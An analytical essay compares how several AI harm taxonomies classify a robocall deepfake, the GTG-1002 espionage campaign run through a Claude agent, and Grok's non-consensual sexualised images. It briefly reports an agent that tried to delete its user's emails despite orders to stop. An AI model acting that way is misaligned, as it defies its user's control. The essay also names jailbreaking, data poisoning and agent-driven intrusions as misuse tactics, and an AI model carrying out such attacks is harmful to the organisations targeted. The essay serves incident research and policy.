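The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts sexual deepfakes in the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which it defines as using AI "to gain a personal advantage over others". Its examples include plagiarism, impersonation for money and "creating humiliating or sexual imagery". The definition may not fit every sexual deepfake, since a teenager who makes a fake nude to humiliate a classmate may gain nothing by it.

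The scheme's history probably explains this. Its first six domains closely match Weidinger's six areas, in which malicious use meant things people could do with text. There was no subdomain for sexual images, and the one for scams was the nearest fit.

As a result, a total for this subdomain can't show whether scams or sexual deepfakes are increasing. This affects most of the recorded incidents involving malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the scheme to the AI Incident Database, puts 329 of 426 such incidents in this subdomain. Only 40% of the 65 frameworks discussed it, compared with 57% for cyberattacks and weapons. The frameworks are therefore more likely to cover dangers that the press reports less often. That could be sensible if the rarer events are much worse, but it means that the repository's percentages are a poor guide to how often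 a harm occurs.

Some sexual images could also fit under "exposure to toxic content", a subdomain of discrimination and toxicity that includes pornography and child sexual abuse material. The intended difference may be whether the image harms the person shown or the viewer, but one image can harm both.

The word "misinformation" causes a similar problem. In this taxonomy, it covers false information that AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns fall under malicious actors. TIME reported that misinformation incidents, as classified by this taxonomy, fell in 2025. Readers could easily take that to mean that propaganda fell, though it is counted separately.

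The repository is more complete than any of its source frameworks, which covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average and 19 at most. But it can only include risks that a framework has already listed, and it has already needed extending. The AI Incident Database still describes a version with 23 subdomains. The numbering also differs between the paper, where cyberattacks are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3, and the website, where the two are swapped, so it is safer to cite subdomains by name.

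### Sorting misuse by tactic

Marchal and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, Google's Jigsaw unit and Google.org, studied how people were misusing generative AI. They started with categories from earlier research and revised them while reading 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases through keyword searches and a tool that scans news sites, blogs and social media. Two researchers classified each report independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They intended the results to help companies design safety tests and countermeasures that address actual misuse.

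*Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data* divides misuse into exploiting what a model can do and attacking the model itself. The first branch has ten tactics and covers acts such as cloning a politician's voice. The second includes jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safety restrictions, and poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Some people in the second branch are protecting their own work. For example, artists use a tool called Nightshade to make invisible changes to their pictures, so that models trained on them without permission malfunction.

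Several tactics in the first branch involve realistic fake people. Marchal and colleagues distinguish them by whether the output shows a real or invented person, whether it is static or interacts in real time, and how people use it. These criteria yield three tactics and leave one combination with no corresponding tactic.

| | Appears to act in the world | Static picture of a moment |
|---|---|---|
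| Real person | Impersonation | Appropriated likeness |
| Invented person | Sockpuppeting | No separate tactic |

A faked phone call from a politician to voters is classed as impersonation, and a fake photograph of a celebrity in a country she has never visited is classed as appropriated likeness. An invented expert who posts on social media is a sockpuppet. A single picture of an invented refugee would have to go under falsification, the tactic of fabricating evidence.

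The questions make the boundary between the first two tactics look clearer than it is. One of the impersonation examples, the New Hampshire robocall, was a recording and could not interact with anybody. In practice, the distinction seems to depend on whether the fake appears to speak or act for the person.

Marchal and colleagues give non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material their own tactics, whatever the answers to the three questions, because both are uniquely damaging and companies generally prohibit them regardless of how people use them. This makes the scheme much better than MIT's for tracking sexual deepfakes. It is worse for cyberattacks, because none of the ten tactics in the first branch describes writing malware or breaking into a network. The closest are tailoring phishing emails to their targets and a general category for automating work.

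### What the 191 cases showed

Nearly nine in ten of the reported uses exploited a model's ordinary abilities, and most needed little technical skill. Impersonation was the most common tactic, usually with cloned voices or fake video. Nearly all attacks on the models themselves were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research: the artists' tool and a chatbot released without restrictions.

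They also sorted the cases by goal. Their figures show that the goal was to influence public opinion in 27% of 249 combinations of a tactic and a goal, to make money from products and services in 21%, to commit fraud in 18% and to harass someone in 6%. They report these percentages as shares of the 191 cases, but a campaign that used a cloned voice, invented supporters and fabricated pictures would count three times. Goals that people pursue with several tactics at once therefore get too much weight.

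Sorting by goal also splits sexual deepfakes across categories. Of 22 uses of non-consensual intimate imagery, 11 were for profit, mainly by selling explicit videos of celebrities or digitally undressing people in photographs for a fee, and only eight were for harassment. The 6% figure for harassment therefore leaves out most of the sexual abuse, even though the maker's motive is unlikely to matter to the woman depicted.

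Only three of the 249 combinations had a cyberattack as their goal. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists may seldom learn about covert uses, such as disguising malicious code. The amount of malware development that Guru and colleagues later found among Anthropic's banned accounts suggests how much a press search can miss.

The dataset also mixes harms with near-harms. Research demonstrations account for about 15% of the combinations, and many of those would count as issues, not incidents, in the AI Incident Database. Other cases were legal and arguably well meant. In February 2024, for example, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control. Marchal and colleagues include such cases because they define misuse as deliberate use that may cause harm, and they think using the likeness of people who can't consent raises serious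 ethical concerns.

These figures describe 2023 and early 2024, before agents could run most of an intrusion. Later collections are larger but measure different things, so they can't simply extend the figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for making images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported AI incidents. It also describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that sorted 499 incidents involving generative AI by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it.

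In November 2026, NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2026). It classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and it concentrates on attacks against agents. It would classify in detail an attack that tricks a company's agent into leaking files, but the use of an agent to rob the company belongs in ATT&CK.

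### Two lists for policymakers and organisations

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society. Disinformation, cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfakes all come under malicious use, along with biological and chemical weapons. They organised the evidence this way to show different mechanisms of harm, and they state that the classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

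The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, so it deliberately omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed. Their omission doesn't mean that those harms have gone away.

The categories overlap in the chapter on influence and manipulation. It is listed under malicious use, but it also covers companion chatbots that make people emotionally dependent because their developers optimised them for engagement, which can happen without anyone intending harm. It also discusses whether manipulative content could reduce public trust in information generally, which is closer to a systemic risk.

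Bengio and colleagues cover sexual deepfakes in the same chapter as fraud, blackmail and other crimes that rely on fake content. They distinguish defamation, psychological abuse, scams and extortion. These categories describe how someone uses a fake, so one image can fall into several. For example, a man could make a fake nude picture of a former partner to torment her, demand money to keep it private and then send it to her employer.

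Terms can also change meaning between documents. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent could be a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would still classify it as malicious use.

NIST separates the three harms most clearly, giving each its own category in a list of 12 risks. It wrote the list under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, after consulting a public working group. The list accompanies a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST also suggests ways to reduce them. It included only risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out speculative dangers from future systems.

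The categories are still broad. Information integrity includes both deliberate disinformation and a chatbot's errors if they spread. Information security includes both using AI to attack other systems and attacking AI systems, which Marchal and colleagues treat separately. If an organisation reported "three information security incidents", readers could not tell whether its AI had been used to attack or had been attacked.

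NIST's category for obscene and abusive content covers a harm that victim-based schemes can miss. NIST points out that synthetic images of child abuse can take investigators' time away from finding real victims, even when the images resemble no actual child and so show no identifiable person to list as harmed.

NIST also suggests that organisations could group the 12 risks into technical failures, misuse and wider effects on society, a scheme based partly on an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues. It places data privacy in all three groups, which is reasonable because a model can leak personal details by accident, a criminal can extract them, and a society can gradually lose privacy. As a result, adding up incidents across the three groups would count some of them more than once.

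Political decisions, as well as evidence, can change such a list. According to a notice accompanying the parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST is working on the revision. The instruction concerns the parent framework, but the generative AI list discusses misinformation at length, and its information integrity category would be hard to keep in its present form if NIST applied the same rule there. Organisations that followed the new version might then stop recording misinformation cases, and the resulting fall in numbers would not reflect a change in how much false content people were seeing.

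### Sorting by who was hurt and how

Two other schemes start from the harm suffered. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts something as AI harm only if there is an entity that suffered harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the two. It distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as damage to someone's privacy or mental health. CSET designed the framework for different users to adapt and used it to annotate entries in the AI Incident Database.

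The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework resembles a form with 29 criteria, including the severity of the harm and the kind of system involved, so that authorities in different countries can record incidents in comparable ways. The OECD distinguishes physical, psychological, reputational, economic and environmental harm, as well as harm to human rights and to the public interest.

These taxonomies class a ransom paid after a cyberattack as a tangible, economic harm. The harm from a sexual deepfake is mostly intangible and can be both psychological and reputational. If the victim loses her job because of it, she also suffers an economic loss. A taxonomy that lets investigators record all of these harms describes her situation better than one that classifies the deepfake only as fraud.

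Disinformation fits these taxonomies least well because CSET and the OECD both separate actual harm from possible harm, and few influence operations have a proven effect. Requiring evidence of harm keeps speculation out of the records but risks leaving out campaigns whose effects are real but spread thinly over millions of people.

Stolen secrets raise a similar difficulty. A company may know that a foreign intelligence service stole its designs but never learn how they were used, so its loss can remain unknown. CSET's distinction between tangible and intangible harm also doesn't rank harms by importance. Months of fear after a sexual deepfake are an intangible harm, but they can be more serious than a tangible one such as a $200 fraud.

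NIST notes that the idea of harm "presumes some baseline scenario" that the technology makes worse. Neither CSET's nor the OECD's categories can provide that baseline, so even a correctly classified incident may not show how much AI contributed to the harm.

### How well two people agree

A taxonomy is useful for statistics only if different people apply it in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to classify incidents, including on a severity scale based on CSET's taxonomy (*How is AI harming us?*). It therefore tested in 2026 whether people classify incidents consistently. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and classified them separately (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*).

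Each reviewer rated the severity of every incident on ten types of harm. Their agreement score was 0.31, usually labelled "fair", on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.56, when assigning incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Some of the disagreement came from incomplete press reports, which better categories would not fix.

The team then compared eight language models with the answers the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. On severity, causes and domains, several models agreed with those answers at least as closely as the reviewers had first agreed with each other. This is a modest achievement where the reviewers agreed so little. The comparison may also overstate the models' performance, because the discussed answers probably contain fewer slips than either reviewer's first attempt and so are easier to match.

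Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU's risk levels. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level on all five classifications. But the team had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on others. With so few incidents, changing one answer also moves the rate of exact agreement on domains by ten percentage points. The MIT team plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for testing.

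Part of the difficulty is the rule that each incident gets only one domain. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that incidents often span several. Two careful readers could reasonably classify a sexual deepfake of a political candidate differently, one as political manipulation and the other as sexual abuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests scoring how relevant every domain is to an incident instead of choosing one. The deepfake could then score highly for both domains, although reviewers would still have to agree on the scores.

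## Three incidents sorted under each taxonomy

The robocall in President Biden's cloned voice, GTG-1002's espionage campaign and the use of Grok to undress people in photographs are well documented but not easy to classify. The software that applies MIT's taxonomy to the AI Incident Database classified the espionage campaign as disinformation and didn't count Grok's images as malicious use. The confusion comes partly from the software and partly from categories that careful people could also read in different ways.

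| Scheme | New Hampshire robocall | GTG-1002 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, going by its definitions | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| MIT, as applied by software | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Exposure to toxic content |
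| Marchal and colleagues | Impersonation | Jailbreaking, with no tactic for the break-ins | Non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| NIST | Information integrity | Information security | Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content |
| Bengio and colleagues | Influence and manipulation | Cyberattacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| CSET | Intangible harm | Harm to the organisations robbed, of unknown kind and size | Intangible harm |
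| OECD's monitor | Incident: public interest, human rights | Incident: economic or property | Incident: human rights, psychological |

The software's and the OECD's labels are published, and Marchal and colleagues use the robocall as an example of impersonation. The other cells come from applying each scheme's definitions to the facts, and several are open to dispute.

### What kind of harm the robocall did

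Disinformation is defined by content, impersonation by method, and voter suppression by purpose or effect, so one phone call can fit all three categories. The robocall was disinformation because it deliberately gave voters a false reason to stay at home. It was also impersonation because Steve Kramer, the consultant behind it, faked Biden's voice and the caller's number.

Voter suppression is harder to establish. An election-law expert told Fortune (2024) that the main aim might have been to keep people from voting or to make them doubt everything they hear. Kramer called the robocall a warning about AI, a jury acquitted him, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

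The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for these calls. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Robocall Targets New Hampshire Voters, Raising Election Security Fears* (2024) presents them as misinformation, while OECD's *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024) lists intimidation and violations of electoral rights among the harms that had already occurred. Much of the machine-written reasoning in the second entry treats the criminal charges as evidence of harm, though the acquittal came a year later. The charges were never good evidence that anyone had lost a vote, but the calls still count as an incident if deceiving thousands of voters is itself a harm, which seems right.

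The AI Incident Database's *Incident 628* lists Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, as a victim. Her number appeared on voters' phones, and the calls harmed her whether or not they changed anybody's vote. That harm tends to be overlooked under all these categories. Marchal and colleagues' scheme suits this case best because it records the tactic and the goal separately, so classifiers don't have to choose between impersonation and political influence.

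### Espionage filed as disinformation

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*, the software put GTG-1002 in the same MIT subdomain as the robocall, probably because that subdomain also covers "malicious surveillance", which sounds like spying. But the subdomain's definition requires an aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behaviour, and Anthropic reported no such aim.

The cyberattack subdomain has the better-fitting title, but its definition doesn't fit perfectly either. It covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, such as malware, or using weapons to cause mass harm. GTG-1002 mostly had an agent break into networks and copy data with ordinary tools. A literal-minded reader could decide that this was neither, so clarifying the definition might fix the error more easily than improving the model.

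### An attempted intrusion that took nothing

OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies the espionage campaign, taken as one event, as an incident under the OECD's definitions because the group stole data from some of its targets. For one of the news articles in the entry, the software wrote that the group had infiltrated about 30 organisations, again counting targets as victims. It also attached three articles about political bias in Claude to the event, though it classified them as describing no harm. Neither mistake changed the event's label, which depends on the majority of the articles.

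The answer changes if we count each target separately. With about 30 targets and at most four successful break-ins, some 26 organisations kept the intruders out. The OECD would normally class those attempts as hazards. The AI Incident Database, which also accepts narrowly avoided harm, could count an attack that defenders stopped just before data was stolen, but presumably not a scan that found no way in.

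Even a failed attack can do harm. If a company pays investigators for a month to establish that nothing was stolen, it has lost money, and that loss would make the attempt an incident under the OECD's definitions and a tangible harm under CSET's. Nobody has published such costs for GTG-1002's targets. The AI Incident Database's entry lists all the "entities targeted" as harmed, which is too broad unless every one of them bore some cost.

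One campaign could therefore be counted as one incident, or as four incidents and 26 hazards. Either method is defensible, but a trend that mixes them would be meaningless.

### Whether users misused Grok or X designed it badly

The users who asked Grok to undress strangers were misusing it. They knew what they were asking for, and many asked in a reply to the woman's own post. Grok produced what they wanted, so it did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues' scheme therefore places sexual deepfakes under malicious use, separately from malfunctions.

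But the design of the product also contributed. Grok accepted plain requests and published the results in the same thread. After X restricted the feature and apparently tightened its filters, far fewer of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, even though X's users had not changed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* also excerpts a Washington Post report in which a person who worked on Grok's image generator recalls hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes of people. That is one anonymous account, but it suggests that sexual images were not simply an oversight.

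The OECD's software has attributed the harm from Grok's sexualized images to different causes. OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) attributes it to misuse and to the platform's failure to prevent that misuse. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) attributes it to a "malfunction or insufficient controls" and cites the company's admission of lapses in its safeguards as confirmation. That admission was apparently a post from Grok's account, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* points out that the AI wrote it. The OECD's software therefore seems to have mistaken Grok's output for a statement by the company.

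The AI Incident Database labels the cause of the Grok episode "AI" and the intent "intentional", but it labels the cause of GTG-1002's campaign "human", even though an agent did most of the hands-on work. News coverage may explain the difference, since headlines tended to make Grok the subject ("Grok is generating") and hackers the subject in the Claude case. In the database's totals from mid-2026, the software labelled 416 incidents intentional but attributed only 281 incidents to humans and eight to other causes, so at least 127 must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". Few of these can have involved an AI system with a harmful plan of its own, so in many cases "intentional" probably refers to the intent of a user whom the cause label leaves out.

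The Grok incident is best explained by two necessary causes, the users' requests and the company's lack of ordinary safeguards. There would have been no images without the requests, and far fewer if the safeguards had been in place. A taxonomy that allows only one cause has to leave out either the users or the company, and readers of the resulting statistics may conclude that the only remedy is to punish people or that the only remedy is to fix products.

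### What the labels do to the totals

The mid-2026 totals cover 988 labelled incidents, with 283 under malicious actors and 109 under misinformation. The count of AI-enabled disinformation could vary widely depending on which categories are included. The subdomain for deliberate campaigns has 84 incidents, some of which are surveillance or, like GTG-1002, seem to be there by mistake. Adding the misinformation domain would raise the count to 193, but 105 of its 109 incidents are in a subdomain for falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently.

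The figure for cyberattacks is even less reliable. Fraud accounts for 193 of the 283 incidents under malicious actors and disinformation for 84, which leaves six for cyberattacks and weapons together. By comparison, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year. Most of that activity never reached the press, but the software also put GTG-1002, the most famous AI cyberattack, in another subdomain, so filtering the database for cyberattacks would miss it. Filtering for malicious actors would similarly miss Grok.

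The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker has used different totals for the same archive. One edition lists 426 incidents under malicious actors, or 35% of its total, compared with 29% in the AI Incident Database's figures. The two collections don't cover exactly the same incidents, so the gap can't be attributed to labelling alone. For incidents from 2025 alone, MIT AI Risk Initiative researchers put the share at 57%. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and the team plans to reclassify all of them with a newer model, so these totals will change again even if no incidents are added.

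Sexual deepfakes are not counted separately in either, so they may account for part of the rise in the fraud subdomain's share of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that this share grew every year from 2021 to 2025.

Atherton sorted by hand the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 and counted 27 scams, 25 influence operations, 12 cases of synthetic sexual abuse and 11 incidents involving agents or cybersecurity. MIT's definitions would put most of the scams and the sexual abuse in a single category of up to 39 incidents, where the abuse would be hard to see.

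Even these groups mix misuse with error. The influence group includes two cases in which chatbots misjudged genuine images or video from the war in Iran, and the cybersecurity group includes an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop. Fourteen of the 25 influence cases come from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older local reports there.

### How stable the labels are

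The AI Incident Database's automatic labels come from a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes as a proof of concept. A Claude model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises it and assigns the categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each kind of harm from a structured list, without the journalists' commentary, which had led to errors. The tool also saves a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace the reason for an error.

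Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. A two-point difference can mean that a minor harm is rated as severe.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's later pilot, in which two people agreed only fairly well on severity, also tested how consistent each model's answers were. Researchers ran each model three times on the same ten incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Rerunning Haiku could noticeably change the totals. Even a consistent model could be inaccurate, for example by wrongly classifying GTG-1002 as disinformation every time.

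### One entry, one picture or millions

Even if every incident were labelled perfectly, the number of incidents wouldn't measure harm. In the spring of 2026, a student in Texas reportedly posted a fake nude of a classmate on Snapchat, and the AI Incident Database recorded it as one entry. The Grok episode, with an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, is also essentially one entry. The editors group similar cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first report, which keeps the archive readable. But an increase of one in the yearly total of sexual deepfake incidents could therefore mean one more image or a million more.

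The OECD's monitor has the opposite problem. It has at least eleven entries about Grok's images. Some cover later developments, such as OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), but several from early January describe the same wave of abuse. The robocall has three entries, so adding up entries would make Grok look nearly four times as important only because journalists kept writing about it.

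Severity scales are meant to solve this. A presentation on NIST's website adapts CSET's and Mylius's work into five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Level two, "minor", covers losses of $10,000 to $1 million or intangible harm that is limited or reversible. Level three, "substantial", covers one to 99 deaths, losses of $1 million to $100 million, or intangible harm that is widespread or lasting.

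By these definitions, Grok would probably reach level three and the robocall level two. A man in Washington State who reportedly lost $13,000 to a clone of his daughter's voice would also be at level two, even though the robocall went to thousands of people. GTG-1002 can't be rated properly because the victims haven't disclosed what they lost. The presentation's rule is to round down in ambiguous cases, so any theft that its victims didn't disclose would get a low score.

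Mylius also warns that the levels aren't equivalent across kinds of harm, so Grok's level three doesn't mean the episode was as bad as dozens of deaths. Recording how many people an incident affected, and how badly, would be more informative.

### Which harms have thresholds

AI developers and regulators also have to decide which harms could justify holding back a model. Many developers set a threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they must add protections or delay release. Of the harms in these three incidents, cyberattacks are the most likely to have such a threshold.

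The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories commit to a framework for keeping the "systemic risks" of their most capable models acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable.

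Sexual deepfakes aren't among the four systemic risks. Signatories must also look for others, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these include risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could add sexual deepfakes to its list. The robocall might not have triggered an assessment either, even though manipulation is one of the four, because a cheap voice clone doesn't require an unusually capable model.

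OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it formally tracks in April 2025. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose damage would be immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

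By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, alongside its existing one for cyberattacks. When GTG-1002 was using Claude that month, Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold for them. None of the three companies' 2025 policies had a threshold for sexual deepfakes.

European law now treats sexual deepfakes more strictly than that suggests. The nudification ban that negotiators agreed in May became law through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December as the ban's start date. The ban covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as apps, whereas the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers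 of the most capable models.

### Whether only catastrophes should have thresholds

The case for reserving thresholds for catastrophes is that holding back a model deprives everyone of its benefits, and developers can test thoroughly for only a limited number of dangers. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, closing the account afterwards would do little good. But a company can often find the accounts behind a propaganda campaign, close them and improve its safeguards before the campaign has much effect. Most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026 had few real readers, which supports this view.

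A capability threshold also makes little sense for nudification. Cheap apps could already make nude images from photos of clothed people, so any competent image editor would exceed the threshold as soon as it was built. The danger depends much more on which requests the product blocks and how widely it publishes the results.

The case against focusing only on catastrophic risks is that much smaller harms can also be impossible to undo. A woman whose altered picture has spread across the internet can't take it back, and X took 16 days to announce that Grok's account would stop undressing real people in images. Even millions of such pictures might never meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because they kill few people and cost no one billions of dollars. A company that measures only catastrophic risks may also first learn of other harms from news reports.

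OpenAI's plan to address persuasion by investigating misuse also can't reach operators such as Storm-1516, which apparently runs models on its own machines. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure before release, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed. The stronger objection to a persuasion threshold is that a high score in such experiments is weak evidence that an operator will find an audience.

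Sexual deepfakes call for a test of the finished product. Before launch, a company could give its image editor photographs of clothed adults who had agreed to take part, ask it to undress them, first plainly and then evasively, and delay the release if it complied. Grok still failed a similar test when Reuters reporters tried it in late January.
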